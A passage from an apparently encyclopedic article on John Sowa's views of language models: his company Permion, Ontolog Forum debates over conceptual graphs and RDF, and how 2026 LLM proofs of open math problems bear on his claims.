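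Sowa contrasts this approach with Cyc, the project Doug Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat's staff wrote millions of facts and rules by hand in a logical language called CycL. Lenat hoped the system would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Sowa says his goals are similar, but his software gets its knowledge from existing texts and, more recently, language models.

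Sowa posted a table, written by Google's AI, summarizing the differences between Cyc and his own approach. It described Cyc as a single unified knowledge base and credited Sowa with a flexible network of theories. Doug Foxvog, a former ontologist at Lenat's company, corrected the description of Cyc, which keeps conflicting theories in separate "microtheories" and lets a user select the ones a problem needs. An engineer can choose Newton's physics or relativity, for example, without creating a contradiction. This is close to Sowa's own plan of assembling a small, consistent theory for each problem, so the two approaches differ mainly in how knowledge is entered.

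Each method has its own errors. Foxvog complained that Cycorp had moved many facts into the base that every context shares, making Bilbo Baggins a hobbit in all possible worlds. That was a human mistake that a person could spot. A program that reads thousands of pages can misread any of them, and nobody may look at the resulting graph. Sowa promises that Permion's symbolic reasoning has "guaranteed precision" with no hallucinations, but logic can guarantee only that a conclusion follows from the graphs, even if the graphs don't match the facts.

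### Kyndi, GraphStax and Permion

Sowa's biography lists three start-ups after IBM. He co-founded VivoMind Research LLC, was a fellow of Kyndi Inc., and is "currently" chief ontologist of GraphStax LLC. The page is undated, but the newest publication it lists is from the proceedings of a 2019 conference, so this version dates from 2019 or later. The biography is the only evidence for his posts at Kyndi and GraphStax.

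He now works with Permion, which is missing from the biography. Majumdar (2024), in *Decisions and Predictions at the Speeds of Relevance*, writes that the company was founded in 2018 and that he is its chief executive. Sowa was calling it "our Permion company" by March 2026, and a reviewer that summer described him as a Permion fellow, so the GraphStax title is probably out of date.

Permion's main product is a "virtual AI processor", software that behaves like a computer with its own set of instructions. Programmers write for this virtual machine, and a compiler translates their programs to run on the customer's actual chips. This resembles the Advanced Future Systems plan to keep programs independent of the hardware. In his slides, Majumdar claims compliance with Common Logic and with the ISO standard for the logic programming language Prolog. He also advertises "zero-hallucination" and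 150,000 hours of development, about 75 years of work for one person. These are the vendor's own figures, and the slides include no tests to support them.

In March, Sowa (2026) reported in *AI Grand Challenge Awards* that Permion had won one of the grants in a contest for the G7 countries and the European Union. By August he was writing that Permion had beaten "all the big guys" and was the only US company to win.

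The Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge* describes a two-week competition to find uses of AI in public services, with up to C$100,000 in total funding. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026), entrants submitted over 100 solutions, and the organizers selected seven after an expert review. Each could receive up to $10,000 for further development.

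The announcement lists the winning ideas without naming the winners. One idea was to assist "human subject matter expertise" in analytic tasks. Permion sells a product called Digital Subject Matter Expert and has listed it in Amazon's software marketplace for US intelligence agencies. This match makes Sowa's March report very likely true, but his August version is harder to support. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *G7 AI Rapid Solutions Labs* records that one of the other grants went to an individual in Britain, so this was hardly a contest among large AI companies. The panel was also choosing promising proposals, which doesn't measure how often a finished product is right.

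### The laptop demonstration

On 3 June 2026, Sowa and Majumdar spoke at the Ontology Summit, Ontolog Forum's yearly series of talks. Sowa argued that language models need logical checks, and Majumdar then demonstrated the software on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. The fullest account is a review by James Lee Stakelum. Sowa reposted it in August, calling it "quite accurate" and adding that Stakelum had no association with Permion.

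As Stakelum describes it, the program ranked 100 web documents with a method derived from TextRank, which scores pieces of text by their links to one another. Twelve language-model agents then worked on a threat assessment at the same time. A logic engine controlled what they wrote, and an agent that could not answer was supposed to leave a gap instead of guessing. To run models too large for the laptop's memory, the software predicts which parts of a model a question will need and loads only those from disk.

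Stakelum reports a speed of 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or 750 per agent. He doesn't give the size of the models or say whether the count includes their input as well as their output, and either could greatly change what the figure means. He also writes that the laptop had no GPU, the type of chip that usually runs such models. The M1 Max processor he names has one built in, so he presumably means the laptop had no separate graphics card.

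Running all this locally would be useful to an agency that can't send its documents to an outside company. The demonstration is decent evidence that the software runs on a laptop, but there is very little evidence that its answers are right, because Stakelum did not check the finished report against the documents or compare it with another system's report on them.

### Stakelum's objections

Stakelum admired the engineering more than the logic beneath it. He promotes a rival, the Symbol Grounding Framework, which Sowa calls Stakelum's own system, and ends by inviting Permion to adopt it. The framework limits users to 33 basic elements, but the groups Stakelum lists (15 roles, 5 relations, 8 link types and 1 verb) total 29.

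His main objection is that Common Logic lets anyone invent any relation. If a hospital and an insurer use different vocabularies, someone must write a mapping before they can share data. With *n* organizations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten organizations need 45 mappings and a hundred need 4,950. He calls this the "Babel Tax" and blames it for the Semantic Web's failure to work at scale.

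The arithmetic is correct if every pair of organizations writes its own mapping. But if all hundred map their terms to one shared vocabulary, they need only a hundred mappings. Common Logic allows this, though it doesn't supply the vocabulary. Polovina suggested something similar in his reply, with a limited set of relations and an open hierarchy of concepts. Stakelum's framework is also a shared vocabulary, but organizations still have the hard task of defining "customer" in terms of its basic elements, and two of them may define it differently.

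Stakelum also argues that graphs of this type break events into pieces. In his example, "Beethoven composed the Ninth Symphony in Vienna in 1824" becomes three separate facts: Beethoven composed the symphony, someone created it in 1824, and Beethoven was in Vienna in 1824. This is a real risk with carelessly written triples, but it is wrong about conceptual graphs, which can give the event its own box:

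```
[Compose] -
   (Agnt) -> [Person: Beethoven]
   (Rslt) -> [Symphony: Ninth]
   (Loc)  -> [City: Vienna]
   (Time) -> [Year: 1824]
```

The 1999 draft addresses this problem. NCITS.T2 notes that if a program stores each relation of the Boston journey as a separate graph, nothing indicates whether the three graphs describe one journey or three. Joining the boxes removes the ambiguity. The draft also allows a relation to link any number of things. In its example, "a person is between a rock and a hard place", a single circle links all three. A designer could likewise write the Beethoven sentence as one relation with four places. Sowa's graph of the bus journey already makes the verb the hub of the statement, an idea Stakelum presents as a discovery.

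Sowa has a stronger case when he complains that a verified fact and a guess look the same in Common Logic. Conceptual graphs can put a guess inside a box labeled as a hypothesis, and the Defense Department project extended Common Logic to handle such contexts. The basic standard has no such label, so a program has to track the difference some other way. A label would help if the person or program applying it had judged the claim correctly.

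### The argument over triples

When he reposted the review, Sowa added that nobody should use OWL or databases of triples for new systems. He compared them to a spreadsheet with only three columns. Polovina's business example was a purchase order line that involves a vendor, material, quantity, plant, currency, pricing condition and tax code. A relation with seven places can hold all of these. In RDF, a designer creates a node for the order line and attaches seven triples to it. This takes more pieces but loses no information, and the Beethoven graph above uses the same method.

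The case against RDF is stronger on logic. Majumdar posted a critique, written by Permion's AI models, that correctly listed "not", "or" and "for all" as missing from RDF by itself. It wrongly included "there exists", which an unnamed node in RDF expresses. Kingsley Idehen, whose company OpenLink Software sells a database that supports RDF, replied that other layers of the Semantic Web's software supply what RDF's triples lack. He wrote that his own AI agents used RDF and ran on a laptop much like Majumdar's.

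Permion also conceded in its critique that Common Logic doesn't specify how a program should carry out its reasoning, so programmers have to add that themselves. Smoliar had made much the same complaint about conceptual graphs in 1987. Majumdar then gave his own view that customers care about results, not whether a tool uses RDF or CGIF. If so, the way to settle the argument is to give both kinds of system the same questions and count the correct answers. Idehen had already asked Polovina, who claimed that conceptual graphs were superior, for a working system that demonstrated it.

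## Judging language models on the Ontolog Forum

Sowa has argued publicly about language models mostly on the Ontolog Forum, where the debate over triples also took place. The forum has a mailing list and runs the Ontology Summit, which it started with NIST, the US standards institute, in March 2006, according to Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2026* (2026).

### His part in the forum

Sowa was probably on the forum by about 2004, though the date of his first post is uncertain. In a June 2024 message that Shkotin (2024) quotes, he referred to methods that "we" had been recommending there "for the past 20 or more years". He spoke at the Summit in September 2019, February 2024 and June 2026. By his count, the 2024 talk had about 11,000 views on YouTube by June 2025.

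Sowa started 17 of the 30 threads mentioning LLMs that a search of Ontolog Forum's archive lists between October 2024 and September 2025. Some members got tired of his posts about them. In *Apologies to anybody who has complained*, Sowa (2024) wrote that he loved LLM technology "for what it can do" and had posted the bad examples as warnings. Alican Tüzün, a young researcher who admired his work, asked to hear more of Sowa's own ideas and less criticism of other people's. Mike Bergman, whose complaint had prompted the apology, replied that the warnings were merely annoying, but he objected to Sowa taking over a thread about a useful paper on building knowledge graphs with the help of LLMs to repeat his usual argument.

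Sowa can be harsh too. In October 2025, he told Alex Shkotin, a regular member who wants to write scientific theories as formal axioms, that his project was "WORTHLESS" (Sowa, 2025). He reasoned that anyone who formalizes a subject chooses among infinitely many starting points and levels of detail, so the probability that the choice is right for anybody else is one divided by infinity. This is a bad argument because it assumes that people choose at random and that a formalization is useless unless it matches someone else's exactly. It would also apply equally to the ontologies that Sowa wants every bank to have. He made the point better in Shkotin's (2026) thread *Let's do it!*, where he wrote that a single car may need any number of ontologies, for its parts and for the roads and weather it is driven in.

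Sowa's news is sometimes out of date. In April 2026 he announced that DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model, had made the giant American systems obsolete. Mihai Nadin pointed out that the article Sowa was quoting dated from January 2025 and that much had changed since. Sowa also credited DeepSeek's success to symbolic methods, although the passage he had pasted describes R1 as a large language model. Another member, Ray Martin, objected to the promotion of Permion in the thread and said it was time for him to leave.

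### The cognitive cycle

Sowa treats anything an LLM produces as a guess. He would test it with the cognitive cycle, a four-step sequence he takes from Peirce. He compares the cycle to the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd devised for fighter pilots.

In *Without Ontology LLMs are Clueless*, Sowa (2024) gave the example of a lawyer who used an LLM to find precedents. It generated an imaginary case with a convincing citation, and the opposing lawyer discovered that the citation was false. Here is how the lawyer could have used the cycle, with some invented details:

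1. Abduction is the guess. The LLM proposes three cases in which a court allowed a passenger to sue an airline after the deadline.
2. Deduction derives what must be true if the guess is right. The court's database must contain a decision with that number, those parties and that date, and the decision must have gone the passenger's way.
3. Evaluation compares those consequences with the facts. The lawyer finds no record of one case. Another is real, but the court ruled for the airline. The remaining case passes.
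4. Induction, in Sowa's use of the word, adds the result to what is already known. The lawyer files the good precedent, notes the two failures, and asks for more cases if one isn't enough.

How to check a language model's answer depends on the question. In a July 2024 thread called *ChatG)T is BS* (the bracket is his typo), Sowa (2024) wrote that a database is enough for simple facts, while complex questions need logical deduction. He also conceded that an ontology alone cannot detect a wrong detail of the right kind. The lawyer's false citation was such an error. An ontology of law might define a precedent as a decision by a court, and an invented decision attributed to a real court would fit that definition. The lawyer needed a database, so the title of the February talk somewhat overstates what ontologies can do.

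Sowa's best example of a check by deduction predates ChatGPT. *Knowledge Graphs* (Sowa 2019) describes a project in which Majumdar and a colleague compared a company's COBOL programs with its English documentation. Their ontology specified that every employee is a human being and that no human being is a computer, but the programs implied that some employees were computers. In 1979, a programmer had needed to bill clients for the time of two computers and found no provision for it, so he named them Bob and Sally and gave them employee numbers. The company then issued paychecks to Bob and Sally for more than twenty years, and none were cashed. Deduction revealed the contradiction, but a person had to work out which statement was wrong and why.

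On the Semantic Web mailing list, Sowa (2025) also praised a check that comes before the answer. Wolfram's software translates a request into formal notation and then back into a restricted, unambiguous form of English for the user to approve. If a manager asks for customers who "didn't order in March and April", the program might display, "List every customer who placed no order in March and no order in April." A manager who also wanted the customers who had missed only one of the months would notice the difference before the query ran. Sowa added that any remaining errors are the user's fault. That overstates the user's responsibility, because the data may be wrong even when the user has approved the right question.

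### What he says LLMs can and cannot do

Sowa has always rated LLMs highly for translation. In Nadin's (2023) thread *consciousness*, he called translation their only truly successful application so far and asked whether anyone had found a use for them in which failure would be a disaster. He said LLMs passed exams because "they cheat", meaning that the web is full of information about the tests.

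Several members disagreed. Dan Brickley wrote that this was "getting silly" and urged the skeptics to spend an hour a week conversing with a model instead of trying to trip it up. Stephen Young joked that his son had got only 94% in a math exam and would never amount to anything. Anatoly Levenchuk warned that the technology was changing very fast, and Kingsley Idehen suggested that LLMs could help software users, a valuable job that needs less precision than steering a rocket. Sowa agreed that people should study LLMs closely but did not change his view of their limits.

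By July 2024 Sowa had a list of three safe uses for language models: translating between languages, including computer languages; answering questions about a small, closely related collection, such as a set of manuals; and generating hypotheses about a larger field for other software to test. He thought a good laptop could do all of this and that more computation would only produce more guesses. He called the enormous systems of Google and OpenAI an irresponsible waste of hardware, electricity and water.

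Decent evidence supported his position at the time. In the same thread, James Davenport summarized a *Financial Times* article reporting that ChatGPT could solve famous puzzles but failed when the names were changed. A person who understands a puzzle can still solve it with new names, so ChatGPT seemed to be recalling the answers.

Sowa's position then hardened in *Apple pulled the plug on AI hype* (2025), where he welcomed a study by Apple researchers that he took to show that "reasoning" models do not really reason. He wrote that abduction is "the ONLY operation they can perform", and that the four steps of the cycle cover every possible kind of reasoning, even by extraterrestrials. Andras Kornai called the study badly designed and linked to a critique of it. Shkotin called Sowa's scheme reductionism and proposed studying the rules that people use in everyday life and in the sciences. I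 think Shkotin had the stronger argument, since we can't predict which problems an LLM will fail to solve by sorting all reasoning into four categories.

Sowa also cited the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI's contractors had paid about $2 an hour to label violent and pornographic text. He took the use of these workers as "UNDENIABLE PROOF" that ChatGPT was less intelligent than they were. Their work shows that the developers needed labeled examples, but it shows little about what a model can do after training on them.

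The strongest version of his claim is in the abstract for "Reasoning Beats Pattern Matching", his June 2026 talk with Majumdar. Baclawski (2026) sent the abstract to members in *John Sowa and Arun Majumdar at the Ontology Summit*. According to the abstract, LLMs are superb at translation and can find patterns in large volumes of data, but they cannot do deduction or evaluation unless they find a similar cognitive cycle somewhere on the web and adapt it. A day later, Sowa circulated a new title and abstract, taken from an article he and Majumdar were writing, which left out this claim and concentrated on precision.

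In the chat log included in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2026 Cognition* (2026), Simon Polovina asked for a demonstration of conceptual graphs, and Gary Berg-Cross asked whether the examples used abductive reasoning and whether the system could display it.

### The point about precision

Sowa wrote in the new abstract that "even 99.9% accuracy would be a disaster" for applications in science, engineering and finance. A bank that got 99.9% of a million transactions right would get 1,000 wrong. Errors also build up when each step depends on the one before. If mistakes are independent, a calculation of 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

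A separate check that misses 1 error in 100 would leave the bank with 10 bad transactions instead of 1,000. But it can only find errors that conflict with something on record. If an LLM turns an instruction to pay $450 into a payment of $540, the check would miss it because the account exists, the balance is sufficient and the payment breaks no rule. To catch this error, the bank has to compare the payment with the original instruction, and if that was an e-mail in ordinary English, some program or person has to read it correctly.

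Sowa's own results show how hard it is for software to read English accurately. In his 2019 talk he reported that software from Kyndi, one of his start-ups, had competed against eleven other systems at filling in a table from research reports. Kyndi's system, which was built on conceptual graphs, got 96% of the entries right, well above the runner-up's 73%, but it still got 4% wrong. In the same talk he acknowledged that graphs derived from English are unreliable, and that his colleagues did precise reasoning only with graphs that came from the COBOL programs or that those programs had corrected.

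### The results of 2026

If Sowa is right that LLMs can reason deductively only by finding a similar line of reasoning on the web, they should do badly on problems whose solutions nobody has posted there.

Open problems in mathematics are a good test because there are no answers online to copy, so the 2023 complaint about cheating doesn't apply. In May 2026, before Sowa's June abstract, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, the problem of finding how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company called this the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that in early August OpenAI published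 solutions to ten open problems, which had cost about $2,000 in tokens.

The model probably adapted methods that were online, even if the answers were not, and a defender of Sowa could point this out. But mathematicians also learn methods from published work and adapt them to new problems. If that counts as finding a similar cycle, then the claim no longer distinguishes LLMs from people.

In a comment added to *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* in August 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that the most notable results proved by LLMs had tended to be examples or counterexamples. This fits Sowa's picture better, because a program can reach an example by guessing and then testing the guess, which is abduction followed by evaluation.

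Guessing examples does not explain the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, though. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in 2026, after people had struggled with it for more than half a century. The conjecture states that in every network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose closed loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them. Because it covers every such network, no single example could prove it. The proof takes a long chain of deductions, and OpenAI's main contribution to the prompt was to tell the model not to give up.

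So the claim that LLMs cannot deduce is wrong, at least for the models of 2026. The claim that more computation only yields more guesses is also wrong, since these proofs came from one of the companies whose giant systems Sowa had dismissed as waste. The proofs don't resolve his separate objection to the systems' use of electricity and water.

### What is left of the case for checking

His advice to check the output separately has held up much better. Vidmar reports that OpenAI's ten August solutions came as 249 pages of formal proof and that a machine certified every logical step. Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It is symbolic software of the kind Sowa recommends, and it applies the same test to proofs from professors and language models. In June 2025, Shkotin started a thread about *Trinity* (Shkotin,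 2025), a system that translates mathematical papers into formal proofs and learns from its failed attempts. He quoted its developers' promise of knowledge that "requires no trust in the AI system itself", and Sowa called such systems very useful.

People benefit from the same check. In *Building the Reasoning Engine at Axiom*, Shkotin (2026) quoted a company's report that mathematicians had recently found and fixed mistakes while formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

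According to Vidmar, two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's August proofs. The proofs were valid, but a formal check covers only what someone has asked it to cover, and validity does not depend on whether sources are credited. This gives some support to Sowa's 2024 complaint that LLMs do not keep track of their sources, and it suggests that at least part of the proofs' reasoning had a precedent.

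This kind of checking is much harder to extend to the fields Sowa cares about most. Mathematicians agree on their axioms and can state a theorem exactly. A bank can state some of its rules exactly too, but nobody has a complete set of axioms for deciding whether a precedent helps a client. The mathematical results also don't show that the checker should use conceptual graphs or an ontology.

Sowa does not appear to have replied directly to any of these results. In his closest comment, posted on 13 August 2026, he wrote that LLMs "can never guarantee 100% precision" and that symbolic methods must verify any mathematical computation that has to be exact. The proofs are compatible with that. He has not always followed this advice himself, as with the table on Cyc that he took from Google's AI.

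### Superintelligence, jobs and regulation

Sowa doubts that machines will greatly surpass people soon. His 2019 slides list early predictions about AI that had mostly failed, including I. J. Good's 1965 forecast that someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. In *The immense power of human intelligence*, Sowa (2024) called LLMs "pathetically weak" even compared with a rat's brain. That April, in *The central executive*, Sowa (2024) wrote that he had "very little faith in anything called AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because a system would need a central part to plan and coordinate the steps of the cognitive cycle, which he thought required far more research. In the *Trinity* thread, he told members not to believe anyone who said that superintelligence was imminent. He made all these statements before the results of 2026 and seems not to have revised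 them.

Most of the dangers he describes are more immediate. He warned in *The future of AI nobody wants*, Sowa (2024), that serious use of untested output is "unreliable, dangerous, and potentially disastrous". He attached a newsletter whose author feared that a few companies would control what everyone reads and knows. Sowa remarked that the author might be paranoid, but that paranoid people make useful early-warning systems.

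He also expects a financial crash. In *The AI Bubble*, Sowa (2025) predicted that the companies pursuing AGI would "go belly up sooner or later" and feared that the reaction would destroy good projects along with bad ones. He cited the free preview of another newsletter as support and said he wouldn't pay for the rest because he already believed it. Nadin replied that scientists should avoid extremes and judge by the facts, and that he worried more about people's attachment to their phones.

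Sowa's fullest statement on AI and society is *Moral, ethical, and practical issues of AI* (Sowa, 2026), which he wrote after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on the subject. He agreed with a correspondent that mass unemployment was a danger. He proposed that the wealth from AI pay for a basic income and free education for everyone in the world, but did not explain who would collect the money or how. He wrote that AI could bring "hell on earth or heaven on earth", depending on whether people from every part of society worked together. Davenport, who follows European work on AI standards, replied that after three years the lawyers there still had no effective definition of "infringes fundamental rights". Sowa answered by pointing to the worldwide reach of the Catholic Church.

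Sowa has written very little about regulation. In July 2024 he mentioned, with apparent approval, that the European Union was restricting companies with wasteful systems, without naming a law. He liked the Pope's initiative partly because it "builds on the best aspects" of AI and does not try to control or limit it. None of these posts discusses human extinction or an AI that escapes human control, so they don't show what he thinks about either.
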